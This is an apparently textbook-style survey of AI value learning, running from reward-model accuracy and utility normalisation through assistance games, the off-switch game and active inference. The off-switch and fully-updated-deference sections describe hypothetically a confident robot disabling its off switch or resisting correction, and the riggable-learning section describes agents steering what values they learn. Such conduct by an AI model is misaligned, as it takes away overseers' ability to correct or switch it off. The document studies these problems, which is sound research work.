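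A reward model's ability to predict preferences comes partly from the language model it is built on. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests how well models capture several dimensions of human preference, including harmlessness. On the easier version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.2% without being turned into a reward model, and a reward model built from it and trained on a large set of preferences scored 79.6%. Scores were lower on the harder version, and no model ranked high on every dimension.

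An accuracy of 75% is hard to judge. A program that knew the tea drinker's values exactly could do no better than predict A every time, which would be right about 73% of the time, because the person's choices are noisy. If raters are equally noisy, 75% may be close to the best possible, but if they nearly always agree, it leaves a lot of room for improvement. Finding out would require several people's judgements of the same pairs. Larger test sets, such as the 16,000 human-labelled pairs from the Chatbot Arena website that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes, reduce the margin of error but don't show how close 75% is to the best possible.

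Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how useful a model is for picking the best of several answers. If a model ranks the best answer above each of three others with a probability of 0.8, and its errors are independent, it puts that answer first only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) therefore also tests whether a model ranks the best answer first. It evaluates 24 model configurations on prompts that express different preferences, and checks whether a model's ranking stays the same across rewordings of a prompt.

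All of these tests measure how well a model predicts what people pick. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a model that learns the same preference will score well. The tests also use existing answers, whereas a program trained hard against a reward model will search for new answers that the reward model overrates.

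## Choosing while the utility function is still uncertain

Inference from behaviour and comparisons usually leaves several candidate utility functions, each with some probability. The most direct Bayesian response is to treat the right utility function as one more unknown, alongside the state of the world, and to average over both:

EU(a) = Σ Σ p(θ, i | y) Uᵢ(θ, a)

The sums run over the states θ and the candidates i, and p(θ, i | y) is the posterior probability that the world is in state θ and candidate i is the right utility function.

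*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) is an early statement of this idea for artificial agents. Dewey argued that machines built to maximise reward would often work against people, and proposed value learners instead. A value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The designers of a household robot, for example, would have to decide whether a smile counts, and how much more a written instruction counts than a smile. They would still have to write the list of candidate utility functions, the prior over them and the rule for interpreting the evidence, though not the utility function itself.

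### Putting the candidates on one scale

Suppose a machine must choose between A and B but is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The first has a probability of 0.7 and assigns a utility of 1 to A and 0 to B. The second has a probability of 0.3 and assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. The expected utility of A is 0.7 and that of B is 0.3, so the machine chooses A.

Multiplying candidate two by 3 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, as it would for any utility function. But it raises the expected utility of B to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is more than 0.7, so the machine now chooses B. The choice switches when the multiplier passes 7/3, or about 2.33.

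Only the product of a candidate utility function's probability and its scale affects the choice. Karni found the same ambiguity in the farmer's bets, with wet and dry summers in place of the candidates. A programmer who enters two candidates has therefore decided how their scales compare, perhaps without noticing.

Economists face the same problem when they add up different people's utilities, and philosophers face it when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several solutions in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. One of their examples compares average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total wellbeing. If we set the scales so that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism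 determines almost every real choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it much less probable. If we make them agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines those choices instead.

A normalisation rule makes some statistical property equal across all the candidate utility functions. A kitchen robot that can cook ten dishes illustrates how the rules differ. The robot has two candidates for its owner's utility function, one that depends only on whether a dish is vegetarian and one that depends only on taste. The vegetarian candidate assigns 1 to five dishes and 0 to the other five. The taste candidate assigns 1 to one dish, 0.6 to four, 0.4 to four and 0 to one. Tonight the robot has the ingredients for only two of the dishes, a vegetarian curry (1 on the vegetarian candidate, 0.4 on taste) and a fish pie (0 on the vegetarian candidate, 0.6 on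 taste).

| Rule | What it makes equal | Cook the curry if the vegetarian candidate's probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between the best and worst dish | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two dishes | 0.29 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.29 |
| Deviation around the median | Average distance from the median | 0.36 |

Both candidates run from 0 to 1, so the range rule does not change them. The curry is better by 1 on the vegetarian candidate and the pie is better by 0.2 on taste, which gives a threshold of 0.2/1.2 = 0.17. Under the variance rule, we divide each candidate by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the vegetarian candidate and 0.24 for taste. The two gaps become 2 and 0.83, and the threshold rises to 0.83/2.83 = 0.29. A robot that gives the vegetarian candidate a probability of 0.25 should cook the curry under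 the range rule and the pie under the other three rules.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say: two theories with the same probability should have the same influence over decisions. The range rule does badly because it favours theories that sort everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value can only range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

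Two older proposals rescale the candidate utility functions so that all have the same gap between the maximum and the mean, or between the mean and the minimum. Both proposals treat mirror-image candidates differently. If nine dishes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 under one candidate, its maximum is 0.1 above its mean. If nine are worth 0 and one is worth 1 under another, its maximum is 0.9 above its mean. Equalising that gap gives the first candidate nine times the weight of the second, for no apparent reason.

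The remaining rules come from different definitions of "equal say". A candidate that gives every option the same utility has no influence, so we can measure a candidate's say by its distance from the nearest such flat function. With straight-line distance, equal say requires equal variance. Other definitions of distance lead to the range rule or to deviation around the median. We can also measure a candidate's say by how much a small increase in its probability would improve the decision, as judged by that candidate's utilities. Equalizing this improvement also leads to the variance rule, while equalizing only how often the increase would change the decision leads to the mean absolute difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because both approaches support it in what they consider their most natural forms.

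Equal say makes more sense for people than for hypotheses. Ignoring a person's interests may be unfair to that person, but concluding that little is at stake if a hypothesis is true is not unfair to the hypothesis. The kitchen robot's owner, for example, may care very little about taste. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

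The rules also require a list of options, with a weight for each. Suppose the robot learns twelve more dishes, half of them vegetarian and all worth 0.5 on the taste candidate. The standard deviation of the taste candidate falls to 0.16, and the threshold for cooking the curry under the variance rule rises from 0.29 to 0.38. A robot that gives the vegetarian candidate a probability of 0.35 would switch from the curry to the pie, although neither dish has changed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fix the weights with the agent's original prior over the options it might ever face, but a programmer has to supply that prior.

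One could avoid this by normalising the candidate utility functions separately for each decision. With only two options, every rule then gives each candidate the same gap in utility between them, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the candidates with more total probability. Suppose three candidates have a probability of one third each, and they rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The agent will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two thirds to one third, so its choices form a cycle.

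Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation and other approaches that avoid direct comparisons can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory than the opposite choices. Such a series is easy to construct if the agent normalises within each decision. Suppose each of three offers gains 1 on two of three equally probable candidate utility functions and loses 10 on the third, with a different candidate losing each time. Normalising makes the loss count only as much as each gain, so the agent accepts all three offers, and the total on every candidate is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8.

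Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with the three philosophers, is less satisfied with the results. In a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that in a certain sense the work failed to find a clear winner. He also notes that if a rule never picks an option that is worse on every candidate, and doesn't simply follow one candidate, then irrelevant alternatives, like the robot's twelve extra dishes, can change its choice, and so can lying.

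Another approach is to look for what the candidates have in common. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, proposes comparing only moral theories that share principles strong enough for a comparison. This seems promising for a robot whose candidates differ about dinner but agree about its owner's health, rent and free time. If one candidate implies that the owner would pay 5 dollars for a vegetarian dish and the other that they would pay 1 dollar for a tastier one, the robot can use dollars as the common unit. It has to assume that a dollar is worth the same to the owner under both candidates, which is reasonable when they disagree about so little but harder to defend when they disagree about nearly everything.

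### When a question is worth asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that if an agent can't learn any more about its utility function, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the probability-weighted average of the candidates. A machine that gives the original candidates for A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 behaves like one that is sure A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3.

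The machine may do better if it can first ask which candidate is right. Without an answer, its best choice has an expected utility of 0.7. With a perfect answer, it would choose A if candidate one is right and B if candidate two is right, and would get a utility of 1 either way. The question is therefore worth asking if the act of asking lowers utility by less than 0.3.

People sometimes answer wrongly. If the answer is right 80% of the time whichever candidate is correct, and the machine follows it, the expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the question is worth only 0.1. If the answer is right 70% of the time or less, the question is worth nothing, because the machine would do at least as well by always choosing A.

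The scale matters here too. If we multiply candidate two by 3, the machine's best choice without an answer is worth 0.9, and a perfect answer raises that to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the same question is now worth 0.7. A machine with badly scaled candidates may therefore bother people with trivial questions or fail to ask about something important.

These calculations assume that the right utility function already exists and that somebody knows it. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) consider agents whose values are unsettled and can be refined. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility.

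### Games in which only one player knows the goal

When a person and a machine work together, the person can also choose what to reveal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what that reward depends on. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

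In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is generally not best for the person. Suppose a gardener picks one fruit, and a robot then picks twenty more of the same kind. An apple is worth 1 to her and a pear is worth 1.2, but walking to the pear tree costs her 0.5. If she were alone, she would pick an apple, because 1 is more than 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. With the robot, picking an apple yields 1 + 20 = 21 and picking a pear yields 0.7 + 24 = 24.7, so she should walk to the pear tree to teach the robot what she likes.

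When a person picks an apple, the robot should interpret her choice differently depending on whether she is teaching it. If she acts as though alone, she picks an apple even if she prefers pears, so her choice doesn't reveal which fruit she prefers. If she is teaching, she would pick a pear if she preferred pears, so picking an apple shows that she prefers apples. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that a distinctive feature of assistance games is that the robot's beliefs after an action depend on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

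Most early assistance games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. If all were equally probable, identifying one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. However, the program starts with some information, because the game draws the reward parameters from a distribution that the researchers defined in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* likewise assumes that both players know the prior over goals.

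### Why uncertainty can make a machine defer

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game shows how uncertainty about the goal can change this. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility, U, to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

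Suppose a robot is considering taking an old sofa to the dump. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the owner being glad, with a utility of 5, and 0.2 to the sofa being an heirloom, with a utility of −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, and the owner decides correctly, the utility is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The robot should therefore wait, even though it thinks taking the sofa is probably a good action.

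Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains because her decision gives it information, just as her answer to a question would.

If the owner makes mistakes, deferring to her has a lower expected utility. Suppose she presses the wrong button with probability e, whatever the sofa is worth. Waiting then has an expected utility of 4(1 − e) − 2e = 4 − 6e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. A robot that is certain the sofa is rubbish expects 5 from acting and 5(1 − e) from waiting, so it won't wait if there is any chance of a mistake. That may be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool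 shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action becomes better for her. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait if its uncertainty and her ability to tell good actions from bad together outweigh that loss.

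A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot then wouldn't know which action to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and that increasing its incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

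The robot must also work out how reliable the person is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot is uncertain about both her tastes and how rationally she chooses. In the related game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), it learns about her from a set of her recorded preferences before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. It will have less to gain from deferring if it has already learned most of what it needs from those records.

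### What happens when the machine has learned enough

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because the person knows something that it doesn't, so once it thinks it has learned this, it has no more reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began.

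Suppose the robot watches the owner for a year and becomes 99.9% sure that she would be glad to lose the sofa. She now makes mistakes only 1% of the time. The expected utility of acting at once is 4.985 and that of waiting is about 4.945, so the robot acts.

The robot might even resist before it has learned anything. In the original sofa problem, if the owner makes mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. If the robot could block the switch, find out the truth from her old letters at a loss of 0.1, and then decide, it would expect 3.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision, and they say that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

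Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine should stop deferring to people once it has correctly learned what they want. If the sofa really is rubbish, nobody is worse off when the robot takes it away. On this view, the danger comes from giving the machine a bad prior or a bad model of human behaviour.

Designers most want an off switch for mistakes such as leaving the right utility function out of the AI's prior, but Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a function that the prior left out. *Astral Codex Ten* imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. People who rush to switch it off may affect its beliefs about colour, but they can't convince it that nobody wants the paperclips, so it will have to attribute their behaviour to error.

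One could give the machine a much broader prior, such as one that includes every computable utility function. The machine would then also need a rule for what each human action implies about each candidate, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish that rule. Giving the machine uncertainty that no observation could resolve wouldn't help either. It would act on the average of the remaining candidates, and it would gain nothing by listening to people because nothing they did would be evidence for one candidate over another.

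A more modest reply is that machines may stay usefully uncertain for a long time. With 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, an assistant won't soon run out of questions, and researchers could improve its model of human behaviour while it still defers. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable temporary safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will still accept correction if its model of people is wrong and it has become confident.

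### Steering one's own value learning

An agent that learns its utility function while pursuing it may also influence what it learns. *Value learners and wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's proposal, argues that a value learner can't simply rewrite its utility function to get a high score, because a fixed rule determines its probabilities over utility functions from its history. But that history includes the agent's actions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes such an agent as selecting the values it will come to have.

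Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easy, so a child with that goal gets a reward of 10, while a child with the goal of being a doctor gets only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother, and so chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child will still ask her, for a total of 9, even though asking the father would give 1 more if the goal were already fixed, whichever goal it was.

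Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a chess program's goal is to win, and a fair coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can change its goal to losing. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the program changes its goal.

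They therefore propose a stricter condition, that the learning process be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect, so its actions can only help it discover them. If both parents always agree, for example, it makes no difference whom the child asks.

We can make any learning process uninfluenceable by asking what the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. But if we tell it to maximise the reward that would have been there if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing one, because what it writes is no evidence about what would have happened without it.

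They tested this in a small simulated grid, with money for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so they counted her answer as the correct one. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Correct reward of the counterfactual agent |
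|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same as each other | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent also knows the answer but avoids hearing it, because it values a 50% chance of being a banker more than the certainty of being a doctor.

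The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every case, but its designers have to decide in advance whose answer counts and under what circumstances. They must also define "asking" and "mother" in terms the program can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to keep correcting a machine's values after they switch it on may therefore have to accept some risk that it will try to influence their corrections.

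## Replacing the cost function with preferred observations in active inference

Every method so far gives the agent a utility function or a list of candidates for one. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, is supposed to need neither. The agent instead has prior preferences, a probability distribution over observations, and it acts to make its observations match that distribution. If it expects to feel warm but feels cold, it turns on the heating.

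In *Active inference and agency: optimal control without cost functions* (2012), Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague recast optimal control problems as inference problems, in which the reward or cost function becomes part of the prior beliefs. In *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues described action as reducing the divergence between the states an agent desires and the states it can attain. According to Sajid, Ball and colleagues in *Active inference* (2019), a reward is just another observation, which an agent may or may not prefer.

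The claim still appears in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which says that active inference "does not require an explicit reward function". The paper's own program has to get a car with a weak engine out of a valley, and its model of the world includes the future observations it is meant to prefer. Prior preferences are therefore mostly a cost function under another name, but the formula does contain something new.

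### Risk and ambiguity

Active inference starts from the surprise of an observation o, defined as −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability of o under the agent's model. This is also the loss formula for training language models to predict text.

To calculate P(o), the agent would have to add up the probabilities of all the hidden states of the world that could have produced o, which usually takes too much computation. It therefore minimises an upper limit on surprise, called variational free energy:

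F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q(s) and the posterior is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The agent can lower the variational free energy F by moving Q(s) closer to the posterior, so perception amounts to approximate Bayesian updating.

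To plan, the agent needs a similar quantity for observations it hasn't made yet. For a plan π, which is a sequence of actions, Sajid and colleagues define the expected free energy at each future step as

G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log P(o, s | C)]

E is the average over the states and observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. C marks a version of the agent's model in which the preferred observations are the likely ones.

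We can split P(o, s | C) into P(s | o) P(o | C), and then replace P(s | o) with Q(s | o, π), the belief the agent would hold after seeing o. (This replacement can only lower the result, and the agent uses the lower figure.) By Bayes' rule,

log Q(s | π) − log Q(s | o, π) = log Q(o | π) − log P(o | s)

Substituting this gives

**G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))]**

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the observations the agent expects are from the ones it prefers. The second term is the ambiguity, which uses the entropy H to measure how unpredictable the observation would be, on average, if the agent knew the hidden state. The agent adds up G over the steps of each plan and gives the plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).

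Writing out the risk shows how it relates to utility:

risk = −Σ Q(o | π) log P(o | C) − H[Q(o | π)]

An agent that minimises risk therefore maximises the expected value of log P(o | C), plus the entropy of its observations. The logarithm of the preferred distribution takes the place of a utility function. The entropy term, which rewards varied outcomes, has no counterpart in expected utility.

Sajid and colleagues chose this formula over an alternative that removes the ambiguity term. They want to describe curious agents, and agents that use the alternative don't seek information.

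### An agent that prefers to be cold one night in five

Suppose an agent's prior preferences are 0.8 for a warm room and 0.2 for a cold one. It can install a heater that always works or one that fails unpredictably on 20% of nights. It senses the temperature perfectly, so there is no ambiguity.

With the reliable heater, the risk is log(1/0.8) = 0.223. With the unreliable one, the agent expects exactly the distribution it prefers, so the risk is 0. Active inference therefore favours the unreliable heater. An agent that maximised the expected log preference would choose the reliable one, which scores log 0.8 = −0.223, while the unreliable one scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.500.

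We can add a third option, in which the heater always works but the agent relies on a thermometer that wrongly reads "cold" 20% of the time, at random.

| Option | Expected log preference | Entropy of observations | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable heater | **−0.223** | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Heater that fails on 20% of nights | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
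| Reliable heater, faulty thermometer | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The faulty thermometer also produces the preferred mixture of readings, but the ambiguity cancels the benefit. In general, the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state equals the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity. Active inference therefore rewards varied observations only if the agent can learn from them, which is why its supporters say it explains curiosity.

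Replacing a utility function with prior preferences also makes the scale of the numbers matter. Doubling a utility function leaves every choice as it was, but doubling the log preferences here changes the preferred distribution to about 0.94 warm and 0.06 cold. The risk is then 0.061 for the reliable heater and 0.115 for the unreliable one, so the agent switches to the reliable one. The larger the multiplier, the less the entropy term matters, and the closer the agent comes to maximising an ordinary utility. Adding a constant to the log preferences still makes no difference, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

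A designer who assigns cold a probability of 0.2 has to mean that the room should be cold a fifth of the time. If the designer only means that cold is worse than warm, the agent will sometimes choose a cold room for no reason the designer would accept. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising reward spends all its time in the best state, while one matching a distribution spends some time in the others.

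The formula doesn't reward planned variety over time either, because it compares the agent's prediction for each step with the preferred distribution. If the agent plans four warm nights followed by one cold night, and is certain of each, the total risk is 4 × 0.223 + 1.609 = 2.50. Five warm nights have a risk of 1.12, and five nights with the unreliable heater have a risk of 0. The agent therefore prefers the unreliable heater, which leaves it not knowing which nights will be cold, to scheduling a cold night.

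### What happens when rewards and preferences match

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares. One square contains a Frisbee and another a hole, and the two can swap places. An agent gets 15 moves and scores 100 if it reaches the Frisbee without falling into the hole.

In one experiment, 100 active inference agents and 100 Bayesian reinforcement learners each played 100 episodes. The active inference agents' preferences were weighted to match the reinforcement learners' rewards. With a reward for the Frisbee and a penalty for the hole, the reinforcement learners averaged 99.8 points and the active inference agents 99.5, both in about three moves. With only the penalty, both types avoided the two squares where the hole might be, and scored 0. The two types thus behaved nearly the same when preferences matched rewards.

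A much larger difference appeared when the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times during 500 episodes. The active inference agents averaged 98.9, the Bayesian reinforcement learners 64.4, and agents using Q-learning, a simpler method, about 66. But the researchers had built the two possible arrangements into the active inference agents' model, so they could recognise a swap after one episode. The reinforcement learners had to unlearn the old location, which took about 40 episodes after the first swap. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with a similar model might do as well. The result therefore supports giving an agent a good model of its environment, but it does little to show whether an agent can do without rewards.

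An active inference agent with no preferences scored about 50 in the same tests. It explored to gain information, and falling into the hole reveals the Frisbee's location just as well as finding the Frisbee does. Someone still had to give the agent a preference for the Frisbee over the hole.

### Setting the preferences by hand

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, published that December, tested four ways of writing the preferences. Their agents had to go from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of nine squares. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn where each move would take them. The preferences were over squares, and they differed in two respects:

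- Hard preferences put almost all the probability on one square, while soft preferences spread it over several, with more for squares nearer the goal.
- Shaped preferences specify a different target for each step, which marks out a route, while unshaped preferences are the same at every step.

The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four types for 200 episodes. Each agent had four moves per episode and considered all 256 possible sequences, six of which lead to the goal.

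With hard, shaped preferences, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. With soft, shaped preferences, the agents took longer to learn, and a few still failed in some later episodes. Without shaping, success rates fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most later episodes.

Torresan and colleagues report that the unshaped agents were at the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These seem to be shares of all time steps. An agent could be at the goal only on the last of an episode's five steps, so the highest possible share was 20%, and the figures would correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each type, this difference is too small to show that soft preferences are better.

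The drop around episode 50 comes partly from the entropy term. Suppose the preferences give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is sure which of those eight squares it will be on at a given step, the risk for that step is log(1/0.01) = 4.61. A route it knows well passes through three of them before it reaches the goal, for a total risk of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried another sequence of moves and gives each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9 at every step, the risk is 1.91 per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The agent therefore scores the untried sequence better than the route it knows leads to the goal. On expected log preference alone, the known route would score better, with −13.9 against −16.4.

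Other parts of the calculation counteract this effect. For example, the agents choose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend it, so one badly scored plan doesn't necessarily determine the move. The effect may also be useful, since an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan learns where it leads. The shaped agents learned less about the grid than the others because they kept to the route their designers marked out. But a designer who wants an agent to reach a goal may not realise that preferences can also send it somewhere unfamiliar.

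Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. They compare soft preferences to frequent rewards, and shaped preferences to the extra rewards that designers add along the way to a goal.

### Learning preferences from the agent's own experience

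Sajid and colleagues tried to have agents learn their preferences. They gave an agent equal starting counts for a positive, a negative and a neutral score, then at each time step increased the count for the score it observed. The agent's preferences were these counts, scaled to add up to 1.

An agent that falls into the hole stays there until the episode ends, so it keeps observing the same result. In some simulations, agents that found the hole early came to prefer it, while in others they found the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the researchers let an agent learn about both the lake and its own preferences, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

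With this method, an agent comes to prefer what it has often observed, so early chance outcomes can have lasting effects. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for warm and 1 for cold. Each night it produces each outcome with the probability it prefers, then adds 1 to the count of the outcome it gets. The first night is equally likely to be warm or cold. If it is warm, the preference for warmth rises to 2/3, which makes the next night more likely to be warm too. This process is called a Pólya urn. In the long run, the agent's preference for warmth settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

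Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success, because in active inference an agent succeeds if it keeps up a consistent pattern of behaviour. They also say that such an agent is clearly undesirable if the problem is to earn a reward that someone has specified. Learning to prefer familiar outcomes may be a reasonable description of how animals form habits, but it is a bad way to give a machine its goals. A household robot that often dropped plates would come to prefer broken ones. Nobody has to write this agent's preferences, because they come from its own experience, but that gives us no reason to think they are good.

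### Learning preferences from rewards or experts

In *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) want learned preferences because they reduce the computation needed for planning. If an agent prefers only the final goal, it may have to plan all the way there before it can tell which first move is best. With eight possible actions at each of 15 steps, there are about 35 trillion possible plans. If the preferences instead rise gradually towards the goal, the agent can look a few steps ahead and move to the most preferred position it can reach.

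To produce such preferences, they propose this rule:

c(o) ← (1 − η)c(o) + η exp(r) c(o′)

Here c(o) is the desirability of the current observation, o′ is the next observation, r is the reward the agent has just received, and η is a learning rate. The agent then turns the desirabilities into a probability distribution.

Suppose a corridor leads to a goal with a desirability of 1, and each step has a reward of −1. The desirability of the square next to the goal approaches exp(−1) = 0.37, and that of the square before it approaches exp(−2) = 0.14. Information about the goal spreads backwards, as it did with the value function in the two-room building. The rule also needs a reward at every step, so someone still has to supply the rewards that the preferences were supposed to replace.

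Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, learn the preferences from demonstrations instead. One of their tasks is the car in the valley, where a fixed preference for being at the goal doesn't help because the car must first back away from it, up the opposite slope, to build up speed. They therefore train a neural network to predict an expert's next observation from the present one, and treat the predicted observation as preferred. At the bottom of the valley, for example, the preferred next observation may be further from the goal.

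They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations for each of three standard control tasks, and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the valley, agents with learned preferences did well, while agents with a hand-written preference learned very little. The method did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the two tasks where they could compare them. Copying the expert's actions worked about as well as the method in the valley and better at balancing a pole on a cart. The part of the expected free energy that encourages exploration made little difference.

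Shin and colleagues present their method as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and claim that it avoids the usual problem of having many possible answers. The method gets a single answer by assuming that experts prefer whatever they are likely to observe next. That assumption may be safe for a skilled driver, but it also implies that the woman who forgets her umbrella when she is late prefers to get soaked. The experts in these experiments were programs from a public collection of reinforcement-learning agents. They had learned by maximising rewards, so the preferences inferred from them came indirectly from a reward function.

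### Why not stay in a dark room?

It seems that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

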